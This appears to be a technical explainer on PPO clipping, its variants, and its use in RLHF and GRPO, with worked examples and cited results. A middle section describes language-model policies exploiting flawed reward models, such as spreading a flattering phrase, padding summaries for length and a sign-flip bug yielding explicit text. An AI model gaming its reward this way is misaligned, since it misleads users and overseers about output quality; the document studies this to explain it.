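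Clipping does have a theoretical defence. Tan, Toledo and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization*, point to the *mirror learning* framework of Kuba and colleagues (2022), which covers methods that maximise the surrogate minus a penalty for change, called a *drift*. The clipped objective has this form:

$$\min\left(wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w)A\right) = wA - \max\left(0,\ \left(w - \mathrm{clip}(w)\right)A\right)$$

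where $w$ is the probability ratio. The last term is the drift. It is never negative, and it is zero at the old policy and for small changes around it. Under the framework's assumptions, any penalty with these properties leads to steady improvement and convergence to the best return.

For a tabular policy with exact advantages, the improvement follows from the performance difference lemma. In each state, the old advantages average to zero under the old policy, so the average clipped term is zero at the old policy and at least zero at an exact maximum. The unclipped average is never below the clipped one, so the new policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state, and the return can't fall.

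In the two-state problem, suppose the policy is a table, the advantages are exact, and each round takes small gradient steps until the clipped objective stops improving. The returns after successive rounds are 1.76, 2.66, 2.99, 3.38, 3.86 and 4. Clipping takes six rounds to reach the optimum, while policy iteration needed one.

But this proof doesn't depend on keeping the policies close. It works for any clip range and for the greedy policy, which also maximizes the clipped objective here. It shows that clipping does no harm in a setting where the policy change didn't need a limit.

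With a neural network, several of its assumptions fail:

- The network can't set each state separately. With one shared $p$, a clip range of 0.4 made the policy worse even though the advantages were exact.
- The advantages are estimates, and a state with misleading estimates can have a negative expected advantage after the update.
- PPO takes a fixed number of gradient steps and doesn't find the maximum.
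- The batch leaves out most states, so nothing ensures a nonnegative expected advantage there.

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, by Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), proves a convergence result that allows for neural networks. It analyses a variant of PPO that first computes an improved policy for the sampled states and then fits the network to it by regression. The best policy found in $T$ rounds approaches the optimum at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, and the clip range affects only the constant factor. The separate fitting step makes the analysis tractable because it keeps the search for a better policy apart from the network's parameters. Ordinary PPO changes the parameters directly, so the result doesn't apply to it.

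The practical case for clipping is stronger than the theoretical one. Clipping takes one line of code and tolerates learning rates several times higher than an unclipped objective does. Wang and colleagues could use the same settings on nearly all their robots. In their tests, PPO did much better than TRPO on Humanoid and the half cheetah, although Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that other differences between the implementations may explain part of such gaps.

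### Stopping early and pulling back

The simplest fix is early stopping, as in Spinning Up. In the run with momentum above, a KL threshold of 0.01 would stop training after the third step, at $p = 0.801$. The divergence there is already 0.029, because the check comes after the step. Early stopping limits changes to the whole policy, including changes in the probabilities of clipped samples caused by the gradients of other samples, but it can't undo the step that exceeded the threshold. It also ends the update for samples that could still have improved the policy.

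Wang and colleagues instead reverse the slope of a sample's term once the sample reaches its cap, which pushes its probability ratio back toward the interval. They call this *rollback*. The slope changes from $A$ inside the interval to $-\alpha A$ beyond the cap, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They set $\alpha$ to 0.3 on most tasks.

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the samples of action 2 in state 2 contribute −0.50 instead of 0 to the slope above $p = 0.76$. The total slope becomes negative there, so the maximum moves from $p = 0.84$ to $p = 0.76$, where both actions' ratios are inside the interval. In the run with momentum, $p$ peaks at 0.871 instead of 0.933, and the return stays above 1.25. If $\alpha$ is below 0.07, the rollback is too weak to outweigh the other samples, and the maximum doesn't move.

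On the six robots, far fewer ratios left the interval with rollback than with plain PPO. A second method, which Wang and colleagues call Truly PPO, tests the KL divergence instead of the ratio. When the divergence in a state passes a threshold, the method subtracts a KL penalty from the samples whose contribution has improved. The table shows average rewards over the last 40 per cent of training.

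| Task | PPO | PPO with rollback | Truly PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,344 | 6,857 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.8 | −6.4 |
| Swimmer | 100 | 116 | 94 |
| Half cheetah | 4,600 | 4,618 | 5,159 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,014 | 3,264 |
| Walker2d | 3,276 | 3,850 | 4,085 |

Each new method beat PPO on five of the six tasks, by anywhere from almost nothing to 25 per cent. PPO used its recommended clip range, while Wang and colleagues chose the new methods' coefficients and used different ones for Humanoid. On Atari, rollback on the ratio did not improve scores significantly. Truly PPO did better and scored almost twice as high as PPO on Breakout, but there were only four runs per game.

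### A quadratic penalty on the ratio

*Simple Policy Optimization* (SPO) drops the cap altogether and penalises the squared distance between the ratio and 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[w_t\hat{A}_t - \frac{|\hat{A}_t|}{2\epsilon}\left(w_t - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Each sample's term, considered alone, is largest when the ratio is $1+\epsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\epsilon$ for a negative one. PPO uses the same limits, but here, when a ratio passes its limit, the gradient pushes it back.

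A sample's ratio rarely reaches the value that would maximise that sample's own term, since the penalty starts as soon as the ratio leaves 1. In the two-state problem with $\epsilon = 0.2$, the penalties add up to $20.7d^2$, where $d$ is the change in $p$. The surrogate gains $1.8d$, so the maximum is at $p = 0.743$, for a return of 1.243. This step is smaller than the one clipping takes, but the steps also shrink as the surrogate's slope does. Near the optimum, each round covers a little under a quarter of the remaining distance, so the policy converges, whereas exact maximisation of the clipped objective made it oscillate.

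The 2025 version of the paper compares SPO with seven other methods, including PPO with rollback, on six simulated robot tasks with ten runs each. SPO had the best result on nearly every summary measure. Another test changed only the depth of the policy network, with five runs per setting. With three layers, PPO had the higher return on three of the six tasks. Increasing the depth to seven layers lowered PPO's return on every task, and SPO then had the higher return on all six, usually more than twice PPO's.

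The paper also gives the largest batch average of $|w - 1|$ during training. For SPO, it stayed below 0.2 with both three and seven layers. For PPO with three layers, it was 0.16 to 0.23 on four tasks but over 2,500 on the other two. For PPO with seven layers, it was between 113 and 4,019 on all six tasks.

These last figures can't be distances between the old and new policies, because the average of $|w-1|$ over fresh actions from the old policy is twice the total variation distance and so can't exceed 2. An average of 4,019 means that the update made some of the batch's own actions thousands of times as likely as before (in probability density, since the actions are continuous). The policy had fitted itself to particular samples, which is a serious failure, but the size of the average is a poor measure of how far the policy moved.

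It is also unclear how much of the failure is due to clipping. The experiment deepened the network without changing any other setting, and a learning rate that suits three layers may be too high for seven. Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that a lower rate might have prevented the failure. Still, the test shows that SPO tolerates a poorly matched learning rate better than clipping does, which is the same kind of advantage that clipping has over no limit. In a further test with three runs per game, SPO trained an 18-layer image network on Atari, while clipping failed to control PPO's ratios even with a clip range of 0.1.

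### A different anchor or a different step

Two further proposals keep the clipped objective and change what surrounds it. In PPO, the old policy has two jobs. It collected the data, so its probabilities are needed to correct for the choice of actions, and it is also the anchor from which clipping measures change. In *Batch Size-Invariance for Policy Optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) separate the two:

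$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}}\,\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where each $\pi$ stands for the probability of the sampled action. The anchor $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ can be a policy whose parameters are a running average of recent ones.

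PPO's clipping uses the old policy as its anchor. With smaller batches, PPO replaces that policy more often, so the anchor advances faster for the same amount of experience and the limit becomes looser. Making the anchor a running average of the policy can keep its age constant. Hilton and colleagues found that they could then compensate for a change in batch size by adjusting other settings, and that the algorithm made better use of data from outdated policies. The ratio to the new anchor can still leave the clipping interval, for the same reasons as before.

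Tan and colleagues separate the calculation of an update from its application. Let $\theta_k$ be the old parameters and $\theta_k^*$ the parameters at the end of PPO's gradient steps on a batch. Their *outer-PPO* sets

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sigma\left(\theta_k^* - \theta_k\right)$$

Setting $\sigma = 1$ gives ordinary PPO. A smaller value moves the parameters only part of the way to PPO's end point, and a larger one moves them past it in the same direction. If $p$ itself is the parameter, $\sigma = 0.8$ changes the clipped maximum of 0.84 to 0.812, which is almost exactly the best shared policy. Setting $\sigma = 1.5$ changes it to 0.91, and the return drops to 1.205.

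Outer-PPO uses a second step size because the clip range affects both the size of an update and the reliability of its direction. A wide range allows large updates, but it also lets the policy drift to where the batch is no longer representative, which makes the direction less reliable. With outer-PPO, one can find the direction under a moderate clip range and then choose the distance separately. If the second step size is above 1, the method no longer guarantees any limit on the policy, since the final step ignores ratios and divergences.

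The baseline in this comparison was unusually strong, because Tan and colleagues tuned 11 PPO settings on each of 14 tasks, with 600 trials per task and four agents per trial. They gave no variant a larger budget, and then trained 64 new agents per task. Choosing $\sigma$ freely improved performance by 5 to 10 per cent on Brax (simulated robots) and Jumanji (mostly puzzles and planning problems), but made no difference on MinAtar (simplified Atari games). Momentum between rounds also helped on Brax and Jumanji. Starting each round's optimisation a little way along the previous direction helped only on Jumanji.

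The table shows the result of one update of each method on the two-state problem with a shared $p$. Each update starts from $p = 0.7$ and uses small gradient steps without momentum.

| Method | Effect on a sample past its limit | $p$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping, range 0.2 | none | 0.84 | 1.275 |
| Early stopping at a KL divergence of 0.01 | ends the round for all samples | 0.762 | 1.261 |
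| Rollback, $\alpha = 0.3$ | pulls the ratio back | 0.76 | 1.259 |
| SPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | pulls the ratio back | 0.743 | 1.243 |
| Outer step size of 0.8 | shrinks the finished update | 0.812 | 1.281 |

The methods that hold the ratios most tightly gain the least in this problem, because clipping happens to stop close to the optimum. They help when something goes wrong, such as when the step size is too large or the optimiser overshoots. None of them acts on states outside the batch, where penalties on a second set of states, such as Tang and Berseth's CHAIN, are a more direct remedy.

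## PPO in fine-tuning language models from human feedback

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, a network called the *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts PPO among the algorithms that made RLHF popular and writes that a variant of it was widely known to have been used to train ChatGPT.

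### Text as states, actions and rewards

The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. Appending a token is deterministic, so all the randomness within a response comes from sampling tokens from the policy. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker, and the reward model then scores the whole response. Rewards are usually not discounted, because the aim is a good response rather than an early reward.

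The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, train it on pairs of responses. If it gives scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ to two responses, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores to maximise the predicted probability of the choices people made.

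### One training step

PPO needs four networks in this setting:

- The policy writes the responses and learns from them.
- The reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before RL, supplies its own probability for each token the policy chose.
- The reward model scores each finished response. It is also frozen.
- The critic predicts, before each token, how much reward is still to come. It learns alongside the policy.

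For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the total reward is the score $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the penalty is also a sum, with one term per token.

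Suppose the prompt is a question about a shop's opening hours and the policy generates "Open until four", which is three tokens plus the end marker. The reward model scores the answer 1.0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The advantages come from generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda = 0.95$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used.

| Token | Reference probability | Old probability | Reward | Critic's value before the token | Advantage |
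|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.50 | +0.43 |
| until | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.60 | +0.39 |
| four | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.02 | 0.70 | +0.33 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.90 | +1.00 | 1.20 | −0.20 |

The first reward is $-0.1 \times \log(0.30/0.20) = -0.04$. The token "four" gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference policy does. Over many responses, these bonuses and penalties average to a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, which is never negative.

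The response's total reward was 0.96, above the 0.50 that the critic predicted from the prompt, so the first three tokens have positive advantages. The end marker has a negative advantage because the critic predicted a further 1.20 after "four", but stopping there brought only 1.00.

The policy now takes several gradient steps on the batch. Suppose that after some of these steps the four probabilities are 0.33, 0.55, 0.25 and 0.87. Their ratios to the old probabilities are 1.10, 1.10, 1.25 and 0.97. With a clip range of 0.2, the ratio for "four" has passed its cap of 1.2, so that token adds nothing more to the gradient, while the other three still do. The critic also takes gradient steps, which raise its prediction for this prompt. The rewards and advantages stay fixed, so the reference penalty doesn't reflect these changes to the policy until the next batch.

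### Two limits with different anchors

The training step compares the policy with two earlier versions of itself, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

| | Clipping | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | the old policy, which wrote this batch | the reference policy, from before RL |
| When the anchor moves | after every batch | never |
| Where it enters | the objective, once a ratio passes its cap | the reward for every token |
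| What it limits | the incentive to change within one update | the total drift over the run |

The name "KL penalty" adds to the confusion because TRPO's constraint and the penalty version of PPO also use a KL divergence. They measure it from the old policy, so, like clipping, they are meant to limit how much each update changes the policy.

Suppose a flawed reward model scores a response 0.3 higher if it contains a certain flattering phrase, although people don't care for the phrase. The policy initially uses it in one response in 1,000. For simplicity, we can treat using the phrase as a single action. If each round multiplies its probability by 1.2, the upper end of the clipping interval, the phrase appears in 0.6 per cent of responses after 10 rounds, 24 per cent after 30 and 59 per cent after 35. In each of these rounds, all the ratios stay between 0.8 and 1.2. After that, the ratio for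 responses without the phrase reaches 0.8 before the ratio for the phrase reaches 1.2. The probability of a response without the phrase can still fall by a fifth each round, and after ten more rounds only about 4 per cent of responses lack the phrase.

Real training runs are much longer than that. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a run of 256,000 responses in batches of 512, which makes 500 rounds. Even if each round raised the phrase's probability by only 1 per cent, 500 rounds would multiply it by about 145.

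Clipping doesn't stop this because each round starts with the current policy as the new old policy, which resets the ratio to 1. In the two-state problem, the same process produced the greedy policy in six rounds, which was good because the rewards were correct. A narrower clip range would only spread the drift over more rounds. The ratio also doesn't indicate whether a positive advantage comes from a better response or from a mistake by the reward model.

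The reference penalty does have an end point. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the policy that maximises the penalised reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

At the optimum, an extra 0.3 in the score therefore multiplies the odds of the phrase by $e^{0.3/\beta}$, and further training does not change that optimum.

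| $\beta$ | Responses with the phrase at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 29% |
| 0.03 | 96% |
| 0.02 | 99.97% |

The early RLHF systems used these four coefficients. Their reward models had different scales, so the percentages aren't predictions for those systems, but they show how sharply the outcome depends on $\beta$. A weak penalty nominally limits drift but still allows almost complete exploitation. A strong penalty also limits real improvements, because a phrase that people did like, with the same extra 0.3, would end at the same frequencies.

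In practice, a PPO run can also end before it reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested for this using a small model and an artificial reward for positive sentiment, which let them estimate the best possible reward at each KL divergence. After 2 million continuations, PPO's reward was still well below that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Three early systems

Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In two of their tasks, the model continued book passages, in a positive style for one and a vividly descriptive style for the other. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough for each task. People preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time on the positive task and 86 per cent on the descriptive task.

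For these tasks they adjusted $\beta$ during training, because runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy. They set a target KL divergence of 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for sentiment and 6 for description. Each adjustment raised or lowered $\beta$ by a tenth of the divergence's relative error from the target, up to 2 per cent. A divergence of 10 nats means that a typical continuation was about 22,000 times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy. That is about 0.4 nats per token over 24 tokens.

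The penalty also defined part of the task. The labellers judged style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model produced strings such as "instantly easily easily easily". A bug later showed that the penalty protected only coherence. The bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Overnight, the model learned to answer every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text, which the labellers had been told to rate lowest.

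On the other two tasks, summarising news articles and Reddit posts, the model learned from 60,000 comparisons to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98 per cent of the time for news and 71 per cent for Reddit. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84 per cent of cases for news and 96 per cent for Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The test was reasonable, since 29 of 30 news summaries and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries contained only supported statements, but copying wasn't the quality the researchers had wanted to measure. Neither clipping nor the reference penalty can correct human judgements that measure the wrong quality.

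Stiennon and colleagues, a largely overlapping team at OpenAI, used the Reddit posts again with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, and supervised the labellers much more closely. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs instead of continuously. They also gave the critic its own network, because early updates to a critic that shared the policy's parameters could damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. With $\beta = 0.05$, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large.

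Stiennon and colleagues then measured exploitation directly by training policies against an earlier reward model, using PPO with different values of $\beta$, and asking people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people's preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. Despite PPO's limit on single updates, one policy drifted 250 nats from the reference policy, more than 5 nats per token for a 48-token summary.

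One error that a policy could exploit was the reward model's bias towards longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher only 63 per cent of the time, whereas human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced people's preference for the policies' summaries by about 5 percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 per cent of the time.

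Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to a wide range of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. People preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's responses 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the desired behaviour. On tasks where responses should use only information from the prompt, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's responses contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

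The training also made the models worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation. A penalty with $\beta = 0.02$ didn't prevent this, because the penalty applies only to responses to the training prompts, while updates to the shared parameters also changed the model's behaviour on other inputs. Ouyang and colleagues added gradient steps on ordinary pretraining text, which greatly reduced these declines without making people like the responses less.

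| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest policy | 0.77 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Reference penalty $\beta$ | 0.1 (news), 0.03 (Reddit), adjusted for style | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Responses used in training | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Many later systems have kept the basic loop, in which the policy generates new responses, receives scores and takes gradient steps, but Lambert describes larger changes to the other parts. REINFORCE-style methods and GRPO omit the critic, which saves the memory that network would use. GRPO usually puts the reference penalty directly in the objective instead of in the reward, and many programs for training models to reason have dropped the penalty.

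### Whether RLHF needs PPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO solves problems that RLHF mostly doesn't have. PPO's safeguards come from tasks where the policy starts out random and the gradients are very noisy. A language model starts out competent, and the prompt narrows its choices further. In the Llama model they examined, after the first token of a response, the most likely next token had about 60 per cent of the probability, and the top 16 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary had over 90 per cent.

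"Back to Basics: Revisiting REINFORCE Style Optimization for Learning from Human Feedback in LLMs" tested PPO's parts one at a time. The advantage estimates worked best at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss on average, and switching it off improved performance slightly or not at all.

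They also questioned the treatment of each token as an action. The reward model scores only complete responses, so one can treat the response as a single action and the prompt as the only state. The simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, then follows

$$\left(R(x,y) - b\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where the baseline $b$ can be a running average of past rewards. A refinement called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) writes $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. If four responses earn 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2, the first has an advantage of $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and the last has one of $-0.2 - 0.6 = -0.8$. Neither method needs a critic.

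This view also removes the mismatch that motivates limits on update size. The prompts come from a fixed collection, so changing the policy doesn't change how often each one appears. With a single state and a single action per episode, the surrogate objective is exact, and the penalty in Qi and colleagues' bound is zero because it contains the factor $T(T-1)$. The remaining reason to limit update size is noise in the estimates.

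Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods on Reddit summaries and a dialogue dataset, using models of about 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference response. "Plain policy gradient" is PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and without clipping or ratios. DPO learns directly from the human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) | Average length in tokens, dialogue (Llama) |
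|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% | 61 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% | 47 |
| Plain policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% | 39 |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% | 17 |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% | 104 |

The simpler methods beat PPO in every column, which is good evidence that RLHF can work without a critic or clipping. It is weaker evidence that PPO is the wrong tool, because most of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE already appears between PPO and the plain policy gradient, which still treats each token as an action and still has a critic. On Llama dialogue, switching from PPO to the plain policy gradient accounts for 20 of the 23 points. Removing the clipping barely mattered, so the likely cause is a $\lambda$ below 1 combined with an inaccurate critic, and changing $\lambda$ alone can fix that within PPO.

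PPO's lowest score relative to the other methods, on dialogue, also comes from a run that looks faulty. On summaries, PPO was only 3 points behind REINFORCE. The dialogue responses averaged 17 tokens, and a judge asked which answer is more helpful tends to mark down very short ones. PPO doesn't generally shorten responses, since it produced longer summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' experiments.

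The result on clipping depends on the number of gradient steps. Ahmadian and colleagues took two steps per batch at a small learning rate, and clipping never has an effect on the first step. InstructGPT took eight steps per batch, and the original PPO experiments on simulated robots took 320. Engstrom and colleagues' robot experiments suggest that the learning rate matters too, since unclipped PPO did well in them once its learning rate was several times lower.

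Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare GPT-4's judgments with human ones or study how far each method exploits the reward model. RLOO outperforms the other methods, but generating several responses per prompt takes time.

The best argument for keeping something like a critic comes from longer tasks. RLOO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so in the opening-hours example it would have encouraged the early end marker along with the useful words. This matters little in a short reply but may matter more in a long solution with one wrong step. Samanta and colleagues' 2026 experiments support this, since restarting just before the first mistake beat GRPO, which scores whole responses, on most benchmarks. Those results are evidence against the claim that partial responses never need attention, but they don't justify PPO's critic, because the model found the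 mistakes itself without one.

Without naming a best algorithm, Lambert writes that one can tune many of them to fit a given task, and that the data matter more than the choice of algorithm. Ahmadian and colleagues' case is strongest under the conditions they tested: a strong starting model, short responses, one reward at the end of each response, and few gradient steps per batch.

### Reinforcement without a limit

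Even a correct reward can narrow a policy more than its designers want. Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, attribute this to how PPO and similar methods calculate the advantage. *Mode collapse* means a policy puts nearly all its probability on one output. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Both words start at a probability of 0.5, and the critic's value starts at 0. Each update adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit (the score that the softmax turns into a probability), then sets the critic's value to the latest reward.

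| Episode | Word | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" afterwards | Critic's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | +1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | party | −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | party | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 4 | wedding | +0.5 | 0.88 | 1 |

Whenever "party" is sampled, the critic's value estimate drops, so the reward for the next "wedding" exceeds the estimate again. The logit of "wedding" has no upper limit, even though the first two episodes provided all the information there was about the two rewards.

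Turner proposes replacing the critic's value for the state with its prediction for the chosen action. Once the critic predicts both rewards correctly, every advantage is zero and learning stops. By then the logit for "wedding" has risen by 1 and the logit for "party" by 0.5, so the final probability of "wedding" is 0.62.

One commenter replied that the critic's swings come from its learning rate, which the example sets so high that each reward overwrites the last, and that these swings don't cause the collapse. A calculation with an exact critic supports this. When "wedding" has a probability of 0.73, the exact value is 0.87, so "wedding" gets an advantage of +0.13 and "party" gets −0.37. The signs are the same at every probability below 1, so the lead of "wedding" still grows forever. The collapse comes from the objective, because always saying "wedding" earns the highest expected reward.

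This growth can be slow, however, because chances to widen the gap become rarer as "party" does. With an exact critic, the gap in logits takes about 22,000 episodes to reach 10 and nearly 500 million to reach 20. A learning rate that falls during training slows the growth further, and Turner accepts that this would probably prevent unlimited growth.

Another commenter attributes the problem to limited exploration rather than a fault in the advantage. Suppose "party" could lead to a continuation worth 2 that the model hasn't tried. Because results have been disappointing so far, the updates make "party" less likely, and the better continuation becomes harder to find. The commenter sees this as the ordinary danger of becoming greedy on limited experience, which many exploration techniques address. Hsu and colleagues' example, in which clipped PPO settled on a mediocre action, fits this explanation.

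The commenters also pointed out that collapse is sometimes right. One gave the example of a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for possibly injuring a co-worker. If these were its only two actions and it started out equally likely to choose either, Turner's rule would leave it choosing the dangerous one about once in 24,000 decisions. Turner answers that he sees reward as a force that shapes how the model makes decisions, not as a statement of which action is best. He also thinks that good reasoning doesn't need endless reinforcement.

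The usual safeguard is regularisation with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. One commenter recommends these because their optimum is easy to calculate, while another says that KL penalties exist mainly to keep updates small. The first description fits a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, and the second fits a penalty for moving away from the old policy. In the wedding example, a reference penalty with $\beta = 1$ has its optimum at 0.62, the same end point as Turner's rule. With InstructGPT's coefficient of 0.02, the optimum would give "party" a probability of about one in 70 billion. A reference penalty always sets a finite limit, but a weak one can allow a practically complete collapse.

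Einhorn tested the new rule on a tiny transformer that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting, which PPO learned immediately. Under the new rule, the model alternated at first but then drifted towards choosing at random, so it avoided collapse but lost the best strategy. Results varied between runs. Turner and Einhorn had also hoped to compare the methods on pretrained language models playing a text adventure, but the models couldn't learn the game. In a footnote, Turner says he originally blamed RLHF for mode collapse in language models, but later evidence made him think it was less responsible.

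## Clipping for large vocabularies and long responses

A simple program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so training on these problems doesn't need a reward model. The responses are also much longer, often thousands of tokens. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common algorithm for such training, a variant of PPO called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but uses less memory because it replaces the critic with a comparison among responses to the same prompt.

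### Advantages from a group of responses

For each prompt, the old policy writes $G$ responses, which earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Every token in response $i$ then has the same advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the policy answers a question four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of $0.75/0.43 = 1.73$.

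| Correct responses out of four | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

If all the responses are correct, or all are wrong, the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others, gives the same differences from the mean multiplied by 4/3. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which some researchers object to. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) omits this step because dividing gives extra weight to prompts with nearly uniform results. With the division, a lone correct response among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, while a correct response in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Without it, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5.

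The full objective applies PPO's clipping to each token, and subtracts the penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\left[\min\left(w_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$ and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio of its token $t$.

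GRPO has no critic, so it keeps two copies of the language model's weights instead of PPO's three, according to Lambert. But it usually needs many more responses per prompt, because it estimates how good a response is only by comparing it with the others.

### Dropping the reference penalty

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO with the reference penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out. The DAPO team reason that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from where it started, so the penalty is unnecessary. They also replace the reward model with a rule that gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other.

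This second change removes much of the original reason for the penalty, because an answer checker is much harder to exploit than a reward model.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, also set the penalty to zero by default when training for reasoning. For RLHF, they compared training with and without it, using RLOO on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The score on Arena-Hard, where another model judges the responses, was 21.8 with the penalty and 22.1 without it. The score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 59.6 before RL to 47.0 with the penalty and 44.1 without it, so the penalty prevented only a small part of the drop.

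A recipe with no critic, reward model or reference policy needs only one network in memory. Clipping is its only explicit limit on policy changes, so any faults in clipping matter more.

### One token as a measure of the whole distribution

Qi and colleagues use their bound for finite episodes to argue that clipping measures the wrong quantity. The ratio's distance from 1, averaged over all the tokens the old policy might choose, is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. Clipping uses the ratio of only one sampled token, which gives a very noisy estimate of that average when the vocabulary is large.

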